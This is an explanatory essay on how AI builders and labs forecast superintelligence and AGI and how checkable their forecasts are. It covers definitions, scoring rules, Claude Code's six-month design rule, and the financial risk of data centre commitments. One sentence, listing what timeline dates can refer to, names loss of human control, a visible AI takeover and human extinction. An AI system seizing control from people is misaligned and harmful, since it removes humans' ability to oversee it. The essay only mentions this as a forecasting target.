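# How builders of AI products forecast superintelligence, and how reliable their forecasts have been

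## Builders, superintelligence and what makes a forecast checkable

Superintelligence is AI that does nearly all intellectual tasks better than the best humans. Forecasters disagree by decades about when anyone will build it, and many of the best-known dates come from people who make AI products. These people also forecast in their ordinary work, because the model underneath a product changes every few months, and a product designed only for today's model may be pointless once the next one is released. They soon learn whether those forecasts were right, but a date for superintelligence may take years to check.

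### Lab builders and application builders

A lab builder makes products at a company that also trains frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all employ lab builders. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and sells a programming agent called Claude Code. An application builder uses models bought from such a company to make products like a research tool for lawyers or a recruiting assistant.

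Lab builders work with models before release and watch their colleagues use them, and this evidence can change a forecast substantially. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, looked inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given that much acceleration by November 2026 a chance of under 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was impatient with the surprise, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along and forecasters could have believed them. But forecasters had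 reason to doubt these descriptions, because a company that trains models also sells them and raises money on their prospects. Lifland and colleagues also caution that staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work may be too optimistic.

Application builders usually get access to a model when everyone else does. They then see which customer requests it gets wrong, how often a person has to step in, and what each finished job costs. Much of their effort goes into the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, carries its notes from one session to the next and works around its known weaknesses. Sequoia's *2026*, an essay that partners at the venture capital firm published in January of that year, describes scaling training as the labs' job and designing harnesses as the application companies' job. The division is rough, since one of the harnesses the essay praises, Claude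 Code, is a lab's own product.

Application builders and lab builders both have limited evidence for forecasting. Application builders learn how the current model performs in real conditions from the failures their customers encounter, but the next release may fix those failures. Lab builders see new models perhaps a few months early, but they cannot observe models that nobody has trained yet.

### Superintelligence, AGI and the choice of definition

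The definition of superintelligence above requires AI to beat the best humans but sets no margin. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, requires AI to lead the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI could therefore meet the looser definition some time before the stricter one.

The problem is worse with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). People have since defined it in many ways. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify how autonomous the systems must be or what share of work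 counts as "most".

Sequoia's partners chose a much looser definition, which they called functional: AGI is "the ability to figure things out". They divided this ability into three parts: knowledge, which a model gets from its initial training; the ability to reason over that knowledge; and the ability to keep trying, correct mistakes and work toward an answer. They believed coding agents had supplied the third part within the previous few weeks, so they declared that AGI had arrived. Their example was an agent that spends 31 minutes searching for a job candidate, drops several unpromising leads and drafts an email to the one person left. They conceded that agents still invent facts, lose track of context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. The definition may be good enough for a founder deciding what to build, but it is close to useless for a forecast because it has no threshold.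 Two people could watch the same agent and never agree on whether it had figured things out.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for AGI, which it defines as AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience. The equal weights are a choice, as its authors acknowledge, and a system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage. Still, anyone can run the tests and dispute the scores.

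In *Do we already have AGI?*, published a few months after Sequoia's announcement, Benjamin Todd considered four prominent definitions, including OpenAI's and the ten-ability test, and concluded that AI met none of them. Models at the time were superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks of several hours, but worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days. He also objected to using the term loosely because people who hear that AGI is already here, and see little change around them, will discount warnings about what the stronger kind could do.

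The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May of that year, uses one of the strictest definitions of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Because the 2050 date is conditional, someone who holds both views gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

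By these accounts, AGI arrived in January 2026, stood at 57% a few months earlier, or is more likely than not to be still absent in 2050. The accounts come from people with different beliefs, so the definition of AGI doesn't explain the whole gap. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, offers a cleaner comparison. In October 2025, its pooled estimate for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was 17 October 2027. Its estimate for the first "general AI system", without the "weakly", was April 2033 when Longterm Wiki copied the page in February 2026. The two dates are more than five years apart, although they come from the same site and much the same method.

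The people who write the definitions often have a stake in them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) audits several definitions for this, including *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework that ranks systems by the percentile of skilled humans they can beat. The audit notes that a frontier laboratory wrote the framework, has a material interest in how its own systems rank, and provides for no outside verification or appeal. Investors who declare AGI reached while urging founders to build on it also have a stake in that claim.

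### What a date refers to

Forecasters call their dates for advanced AI "timelines", but a date such as 2027 may refer to any of six events that Mowshowitz lists. Three are the development of a system with a particular capability, the point at which AI has taken over AI research and humans are out of the loop, and some effect in the physical world. The other three concern loss of control: the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and human extinction.

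Intermediate milestones help to distinguish these. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three. The first, the Automated Coder, is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The second, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2026 the group judged that the second milestone would probably be reached in 2027 and gave the third a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

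They place the two so close together because they expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human work. The effect outside the laboratories is a separate dispute. Some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be nearly that large. Someone can expect research to be automated early and still expect most offices to change slowly over the decade. Because of this disagreement, METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on forecasting questions.

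A capability forecast predicts what a model will be able to do under test, while a deployment forecast predicts how far people will use that capability in real work, or what effect it will have there. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or AI's spread through the economy. The same Sequoia investors who announced AGI observed in another essay, *AI in 2026*, that big enterprises were struggling to implement AI in-house and growing disappointed with it. These two claims are compatible because only the first is about capability. At Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*, an event for founders and researchers, one of the firm's partners advised founders to exploit the "diffusion gap" between what models can do and what large companies do with them.

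Deployment depends on things that model tests don't cover, such as who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual investor-led review that publishes predictions and grades them a year later. In 2025 it forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that spending on advertising through such agents would reach $5 billion. A year later it could establish neither figure and marked the forecast a miss. Agents could shop by then, but as far as the record showed, shoppers and retailers had not adopted them on anything near that scale.

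Forecasts also differ in how far ahead they look. Some cover a planning cycle, the period (often months) for which a product team commits its work before revising the plan. Long-run forecasts concern AI several years ahead, beyond any current product plan. Sequoia's essay contains both near-term advice on what founders should build for 2026 and 2027 and a long-run forecast. The forecast extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the essay took to double about every seven months. On that trend, AI would go from half an hour of reliable work at the start of 2026 to a full working day by 2028 and a century's worth by 2037.

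Accurate forecasts at one horizon are little evidence of accuracy at the other. Going from half-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes four doublings. If each doubling takes nine months instead of seven, the milestone arrives eight months late, and a product team can adjust for that when it next revises its plans. Going from half an hour to a century of working days takes between 18 and 19 doublings, so the same two-month error per doubling delays the date by about three years. The longer forecast also assumes that the trend holds throughout, which a team planning two quarters ahead doesn't need to assume.

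### How to grade a forecast

A gradable forecast needs a date and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. The State of AI Report gives each of its predictions a named event, a threshold and a deadline. It later grades its own predictions as hits, partials or misses, without changing the original wording, and warns readers to be suspicious of the partials. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded this a miss because the spending reached that level only after the deadline. A team that had budgeted for the original date would have lost money.

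Even practised forecasters sometimes make forecasts that are hard to check. One of the nine forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027", which gives a date but doesn't define AGI. On Sequoia's definition, AGI already existed when the forecast was written, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires an AI that outdoes leading professionals in every desk job.

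*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a set of personal forecasts for the year, comes much closer to the ideal. It pairs tasks that the forecaster thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year with harder ones at about 20%. One of the 80% tasks was to play Pokémon, or a video game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and only a generic harness. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time, in about 112,000 steps. Like most criteria, this one leaves some room for argument, in this case over whether a typical ten-year-old plays better than that. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists the gaming of resolution criteria among the nuisances of prediction markets, where money can depend on how a phrase is read.

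Some forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume no deliberate slowdown. If the condition isn't met, the forecast can't be counted as right or wrong. Such a forecast also needs a criterion for deciding whether the condition was met. Otherwise, a forecaster can excuse any miss by pointing to some slowdown.

With a probability attached, a forecast can earn a score in place of a bare hit or miss. Meteorologists had quarrelled for half a century over how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now bears his name. For a yes-or-no question the usual form is

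(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
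| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, and it also rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 60% but announces 90% to sound bold should expect a score of 0.33, worse than the 0.24 expected from announcing 60%.

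Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Establishing that someone is well calibrated takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% will still see three or more fail about one time in fourteen. A single failure at 90% is therefore weak evidence about the forecaster, and a single success is even weaker evidence. Good calibration also doesn't require insight. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

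Many public remarks about superintelligence can't be scored. An executive who says "we may see" it by some year gives a date but no probability, and can claim to have been right whether or not it arrives. If it doesn't arrive, reading "may" as 10% gives a score of 0.01 and reading it as 60% gives 0.36, and nothing in the wording shows which reading is correct. "Likely" is somewhat better because it at least commits the speaker to a probability above 50%.

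## Claude Code and designing for the model six months ahead

Anthropic's engineers designed their programming agent, Claude Code, for a model that did not yet exist. A programmer types a request into a terminal, a text-only window for running commands, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs it. Boris Cherny, who built the first version, recommended his team's planning rule to founders in Y Combinator's podcast interview *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (2026), transcribed by Versolexis: "We build for the model six months from now." The rule requires a forecast, though a much smaller one than a date for superintelligence.

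### From music player to coding agent

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024. His job was to prototype what might come next, according to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026). Most coding products then worked inside a programmer's editor and finished lines the programmer had begun. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalled a feeling of "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do things nobody had built a product for.

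Cherny started with a small chat program, mainly to learn how Anthropic's programming interface worked. He built it in the terminal so he wouldn't have to design any graphics. Then he gave the model a tool for running commands and asked it what music he was listening to. The model wrote a short script, in a language Cherny doesn't know, that looked up the song in his music player. He posted a demonstration for his colleagues and got two reactions.

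People near his desk began using it anyway. Gergely Orosz's *How Claude Code is built* (2025) reports that when the team offered a sturdier version to Anthropic's engineers in November 2024, about 20% of them used it on the first day and half by the fifth. They used it for more than writing code. Cherny had it run Git, which tracks versions of code, and others had it manage servers. Some engineers tried it on unit tests, small automatic checks where a mistake does little damage.

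Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Cherny later told Y Combinator that it was writing perhaps 10% of his code at the time. In Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, an interview published two days after that one, he put the figure at 20%, rising to 30% by May, according to Versolexis's transcript. But in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview from May 2025, he estimated that Claude had written 80–90% of Claude Code's own code. That estimate covers a whole team's work on one project, but it is still hard to reconcile with his later memory of writing most of his code in Cursor, a rival product. The low figures may be less reliable, because they are recollections and a low starting point makes a better story.

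Cherny dates the first big change to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Orosz found that Claude Code usage grew more than tenfold in the next three months. But the product also moved to general release that May, so the better model can't have caused all of the growth. Cherny says he stopped editing code by hand in November 2025, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.5. His plan to build for a future model began to succeed about eight months after the first prototype and fully succeeded after about fourteen, at least in his own work.

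### The method, step by step

A team working this way first looks for a task that the current model usually fails at but sometimes completes. If a model never completes a task, the ability could be one release away or ten, but a model that succeeds one time in four already has the ability and needs to become reliable. Coding in a terminal was like this in late 2024. The model could write a working script, but by Cherny's account the model worked for about 30 seconds before going wrong.

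The team then builds a thin product around the task, giving the model tools and a goal and as little else as possible. Cherny calls the parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses "scaffolding". He estimates that scaffolding might improve results by 10–20% and that the next model usually eliminates the gain, so he counts it as technical debt, code that someone will have to replace later. The team kept the terminal partly for this reason, since it couldn't think of an interface that would still be relevant in six months. A thin product still has to be useful for something from the start, or nobody will use it long enough to find out where it fails. Claude Code, for example, was useful for Git well before it was good at programming.

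Each new model then gets the same tests. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, asked successive Claude models to add tables to Excalidraw, a whiteboard app. According to AI Productivity, the early models failed unpredictably, and by March 2026 the latest one succeeded in a single attempt. One task can mislead, so the team also runs a large set of automatic tests before it switches to a new model. Retesting also helps keep people from relying on outdated experience with older models. Cherny was once hunting for a memory leak with a debugger, as he always had, when a newer colleague asked Claude Code to find it, and it found the leak before he did.

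Last, the team deletes whatever the new model makes unnecessary. Cherny said in February 2026 that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier. A few months later, the team cut the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its newest models by 80%, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Some of the deleted text had become harmful. Models from around Opus 4's generation had needed many examples, but newer ones did more inventive work without them. Older models still get the full instructions, so the team has to test each model to find out what it needs.

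Users may still want a feature after the model has improved enough for the team to remove it. Early versions of Claude Code listed every file the agent read, because it often read the wrong one and a person had to catch the mistake. Once the agent rarely made that mistake, the team replaced the list with a short summary. Anthropic's staff used the new display for a month before release, but outside programmers objected, so the team added a setting to restore the details.

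### What the team had to forecast

To choose a product this way, a team has to predict which abilities will improve next and whether they will improve enough to make the product useful. It also has to estimate how long that will take, but only well enough to know whether it can wait that long.

The May 2025 interview is good evidence of what the planners believed, because they gave it before Opus 4 came out. Wu said the team asked itself what models would be really good at in three months. When the hosts asked how anybody could calibrate three months of progress, she called the number arbitrary and said Anthropic tended to release a model every couple of months. She was more definite that models would take on more complex tasks with less supervision, find the information they needed and combine tools better. Cherny said he wanted a product "much earlier on that curve" than the popular code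 editors, one that might be big in a year or however long it took. Since neither of them gave a firm date, the figure of six months, which closely matches the gap between November 2024 and May 2025, may partly reflect hindsight.

Designing for the model six months ahead doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. People who expect it in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 can agree that the next model will finish longer coding tasks, and can build the same product. Cherny also makes bolder forecasts, such as his March 2026 prediction that AI would largely automate software engineering by the end of the year, but a team could think that prediction absurd and still follow his method.

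Cherny was right about what models would learn to do, but less accurate about how people would use the product. He says that in early 2025 he would have guessed that users would move on from the terminal after three months. A year later it was still in heavy use, although by then he did about two-thirds of his own work in the desktop and phone apps. He also expected Anthropic to sell Claude Code to the management of large companies. Instead, engineers tried it at weekends and brought it to work. Neither error did much harm, because the product was small and the team could change course within days.

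### Ramp and Spotify

Application builders have adopted the rule of designing for the model six months ahead. Anthropic (2026) advertised a conference panel by saying that every AI-native founder is betting on where models will be in six months. Engineers at Ramp and Spotify have given more informative accounts, describing what they built and what they threw away.

Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software. In *Office Hours*, an Anthropic series in which Cherny interviews customers, Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, said the company tries to build for what will be possible in three to six months. Its engineers made an internal coding agent called Inspect and gave it access to most of what a human colleague uses, including the code, error logs and support tickets. They have repeatedly removed scaffolding that newer models made unnecessary.

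When Inspect fails, the engineers compare what it did with the steps it should have taken, and ask whether it lacked information or a tool. If so, Ramp can fix the problem at once. If not, the remedy may be to wait for a better model. This helps Ramp decide whether to build or wait without forecasting any particular release.

Sengottuvelu also cautioned that a product designed for future models still has to work today, or Ramp won't have a business. When he got access to Claude Fable, he first let it write code for the company's testing system, where a bug could do little harm, and ran that code alongside the existing version for several weeks. He then gave it two stubborn problems in Ramp's main codebase, and it made a lot of progress on both. He wants his engineers to keep track of the problems a model fails at so they can try them on the next one.

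Spotify began using AI agents to help maintain its code. Niklas Gustavsson, its chief architect, said in another of Anthropic's *Office Hours* interviews that five or six years ago the code was growing about seven times as fast as the engineering staff. Engineers wrote scripts to make routine changes across thousands of components, but a script that covered every odd case could run to thousands of lines. They tried early language models and mostly failed. Adding a judge, a second model that checked whether each change did what the engineers had intended, raised the success rate from roughly 20–30% to 80%. Spotify later removed the judge because the coding agent had become good enough to work without it, which Gustavsson recalled happening with Claude 3 or 4.

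Cherny would call the judge scaffolding, but its benefit was several times the 10–20% he gives as typical. Waiting for a better model would have left Spotify with a tool that failed most of the time. Scaffolding is worth building if it helps enough to justify the work before a new model replaces it. That depends on both how soon the model arrives and how bad the product is without the scaffolding, so Cherny's advice to wait suits a product that is already tolerable.

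Gustavsson is also the clearest example of a practitioner who underestimated the pace. Around September 2025, Cherny told him that nobody would be using an IDE, the editor in which programmers traditionally write and test code, by the end of the year. Gustavsson thought this was crazy but didn't say so. He could imagine it happening in perhaps two years. He stopped using one himself two months later, a change he credits to Opus 4.5, so his estimate was about twelve times too long for his own work.

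If Gustavsson remembers it correctly, Cherny's prediction was wrong too, because it was about everyone. In spring 2026 Cherny asked a couple of hundred founders at Y Combinator, which funds young startups, whether Claude Code wrote all of their code. About half raised their hands, though they were among the keenest users. He also accepted that models still made mistakes in large companies' big, complicated codebases.

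Before agents arrived, Spotify had strengthened its automatic tests so that scripts could change code without a person checking every edit, and had made its code more uniform to help human engineers. Both changes turned out to help agents, so some of Spotify's most useful preparation didn't depend on guessing when models would improve.

Ramp and Spotify show that a company can plan this way without training its own models, but they are a favourable sample because Anthropic chose them as customers worth publicising and most of the tools they described are for their own staff. A customer whose agent pays the wrong bill is less likely to give it a second chance than an engineer who can throw away a bad code change and try again.

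### Shorter specifications and roadmaps

Planning at Anthropic has become much shorter. Wu told Willison that two years earlier a product manager would typically interview customers, spend six months agreeing requirements with other departments and write a thorough specification before anyone wrote code. Going from idea to working product used to take six to twelve months and now takes perhaps a week. In an earlier interview, summarized in Podcast Digest's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else*, she said that features that once took six months came to take one month and then, sometimes, a day. These are her impressions of the fastest work, and she makes an exception for infrastructure, where engineers still have to get all the details right.

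Prototypes have replaced much of the paperwork. Cherny made about 20 versions of a to-do list feature over two days and picked one by trying them. He wrote "plan mode", which tells the agent to propose a plan before touching any code, in half an hour on a Sunday night, and users had it on Monday. In Yan's *Product development in the agentic era*, a product manager at Anthropic describes building real agents on draft versions of a new programming interface. Her team reshaped the design several times because of problems that, she says, weeks of reviewing documents would not have revealed. The Claude Code team decides what to release by giving each feature to Anthropic's staff and checking whether enough of them keep using it.

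The team still has a longer plan, but it mostly gives a direction. Cherny sets out where the product should be in three to six months, and Wu works out how to get there. Faster building also makes forecasting less necessary. The team must guess what the model will be like at launch if a feature takes six months to build, but can wait for the model if it takes a week. The six-month rule is therefore most useful for choices that are slow to reverse, such as which product to make.

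### Testing the lesson

Claude Code became an example of good planning after it succeeded, so it is weak evidence for designing around future models. Cherny spent his first month at Anthropic on prototypes, most of which never came close to release, and he thinks about half his ideas are bad. A fair test would include the products that other teams started for the same reason and then abandoned.

Two consumer devices from 2024 show how such a bet can fail. Humane began selling its AI Pin that April for $699 plus $24 a month. Owners clipped it to their clothes and talked to it instead of using a phone. Reviewers found that it answered slowly and often got things wrong. It also overheated and had poor battery life, so a better model would have fixed only some of its problems. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and Humane switched off the service the pins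 relied on.

The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld gadget that went on sale the same spring, is the clearer case. Its makers promised an AI that would operate apps for its owner to do things like order a meal or book a trip. At launch it worked with four services, and not reliably. Rabbit was right about what AI would be able to do, but about two years early. In spring 2026, Cherny told Platformer that Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had booked him eight flights and five hotels in a couple of hours, and that its only mistake was a hotel at around $5,000 a night.

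Cherny's first version, also from 2024, was early too, but this did him little harm. He had built it in a couple of days, and his first users were colleagues who paid nothing, could check its output themselves, and could use it for small chores while they waited for a better model. Rabbit could improve its software after launch, but by then customers had paid for the finished assistant and reviewers had judged it. A team that follows the six-month rule should therefore ask what happens if the model takes two years instead. Claude Code would still have been a modest tool that automated Git, but a company that has borrowed to build data centres may not survive the wait.

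Cherny's team had one more advantage that Ramp and Spotify lack. Wu says it meets often with Anthropic's researchers to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do. Anthropic had also decided long before to focus on coding, which it saw as the route to safe AGI. When Cherny bet that Claude would get better at programming, his employer was already working to make that happen. Application builders can read the research goals that labs publish, and Wu says Anthropic's blog posts often discuss its aim of having models do longer and longer tasks. But builders can't set those goals, and a lab may never train its models for the ability a particular product needs.

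## Data centre commitments and the cost of being wrong about the next few years

Product teams can often wait to see the next model before making expensive decisions, but the companies that supply their computing power can't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that a data centre takes a year or two to build. Whoever orders one therefore has to guess how much customers will pay for AI after the data centre opens.

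### What the companies have committed

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is rough because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money is for things like content deals.

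Spending on data centres comes well before the income from them. It has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash on operations and investment than they bring in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the money may never pay off.

These five companies have older businesses that can absorb a mistake, but OpenAI and Anthropic have much less to fall back on. OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade, according to a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be nearly $190 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026 was about $50 billion.

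*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

AI companies usually describe their income as a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a year. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, and the Financial Times reported on 8 October that it was approaching $50 billion. The lower figure mainly reflected a difference in accounting rather than a shortfall in revenue.

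When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, as Mills explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Accounts conflict over who made the attempt. According to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), some sources blamed an investor's estimate, while Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure.

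A day later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. That required 40% growth from $50 billion in three months, which didn't seem outlandish because OpenAI's chief financial officer had just reported 70% growth in the previous three. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes a Journal report that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below the company's internal expectations. To reach $70 billion on time, OpenAI would have to grow 40% in December alone.

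The Journal's sources blame at least part of the shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had its own sales figures and unreleased models to go on and was forecasting less than three months ahead, but it still misjudged how much people would spend. This is a single case that rests on anonymous sources, and a company raising money has a reason to give investors a high number. But the shortfall against internal expectations is harder to explain that way. OpenAI has also had to guess its revenue for 2030.

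### Why Amodei limits his purchases

Amodei told Patel that he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" soon. He means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do digital work through the same interfaces people use. This definition is close to superintelligence, but it also covers AI that only matches the laureates. His hunch was that such AI had a 50/50 chance of arriving in one to three years, and he gave it at least a 95% chance of arriving within ten. Patel asked why, if Amodei believed this, he wasn't buying the biggest data centre he could get.

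Amodei answered that there are two delays to forecast. He was fairly confident about the time until the technology exists, but thought the time until it earns trillions of dollars could be one year or two, or at a stretch five. Even if an AI could invent cures for diseases, the cures would still have to be tested, approved and manufactured. The data centre bill depends on both delays.

He then gave an example. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to a run rate of around $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order computing power to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years, but it would have to do so long before it knew whether the revenue would come. The table compares that spending with four outcomes. Amodei gave the $800 billion case himself, and the last two rows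 follow from his remarks that growing fivefold, or being a year late, would also ruin the company.

| What happens to revenue | Annual rate at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against the $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| It grows tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| It falls 20% short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| It grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| It reaches each level a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

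Amodei slightly overstated the risk when he said that even in the $800 billion case "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its S-1, and 박 reports that the share sale raised another $81 billion. Together these would cover a $200 billion gap for about a year, or a $900 billion gap for less than three months, if Anthropic had no other costs. A company could be right about where AI is going and still go bankrupt because its timing was off by a year.

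Another of Amodei's examples shows how little forecasting error even a profitable company can absorb. Suppose it spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training new models and half for serving customers, and the serving half brings in $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is a third lower than expected, revenue is $100 billion and the profit is gone. A business growing tenfold a year increases its revenue by half in about two months, so it could lose the whole profit if customers arrived two months later than planned. Amodei called buying next year's computing power a "hellish demand prediction problem".

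Buying too little also costs money. A company short of computing power has to limit usage, delay new customers or pay more for capacity elsewhere, as an analyst says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. But the company survives, and Amodei said he had therefore bought enough to profit from strong growth, though not enough for another full year of tenfold growth.

Amodei's revenue assumptions turned out to be too cautious for the first half of 2026. At tenfold annual growth, a run rate of $10 billion in January would become about $26 billion at the end of May and $38 billion at the end of July. Anthropic's actual run rate reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). Growth then slowed in the third quarter. Amodei had refused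 to bet the company on tenfold growth because it looked absurdly steep. Seven months of faster growth don't make that refusal a mistake, because the bet depended on revenue at the end of 2027.

### Six months against three years

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows in *t* months by a factor of

2^(t/d)

METR's estimates of how often the length of tasks AI can complete doubles have ranged from about every seven months to every 3.6 months. Both rates are fast, and they are hard to tell apart over a short period.

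| Months ahead | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.75 times |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 3.1 times |
| 24 | 11-fold | 102-fold | 9.4 times |
| 36 | 35-fold | 1,024-fold | 29 times |

If AI can manage one-hour tasks today, in six months it will manage tasks of 1.8 hours on the slower trend and 3.2 hours on the faster one. A product team might well build the same thing in either case. After three years, the slower trend gives 35 hours, a bit less than a working week, and the faster one gives 1,024 hours, about half a working year, so a company would need a different plan for each.

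The last column grows this way because the error compounds. Three years contain six periods of six months, and 1.75 to the sixth power is about 29.

This is why a good record over six months is weak evidence of accuracy over three years. If two forecasters each believed in a different one of the two trends, they could both publish a new forecast every six months, starting from the latest measurement. Whichever trend is real, the forecaster who is wrong would be off by a factor of 1.75 each time, and might still get a reputation for being roughly right, because each new measurement removes the old error before it can build up. In a three-year forecast, the error keeps growing because no new measurement corrects it.

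If a forecaster is too high about as often as too low, the errors partly cancel, and six independent errors of that size typically leave a three-year forecast off by a factor of about four. If all six lean the same way, the factor is 29. It takes a run of results to show whether a forecaster is biased, and back-to-back six-month forecasts produce only two a year. Even an unbiased record doesn't guarantee that the trend will last, because chips could run short, or AI could begin to speed up its own development much more than it has so far.

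Amodei's tenfold annual growth in revenue is also a doubling every 3.6 months, while fivefold growth is a doubling every 5.2 months. With that difference of about seven weeks in doubling time, revenue after two years is $250 billion instead of $1 trillion.

### Plans that can change and contracts that can't

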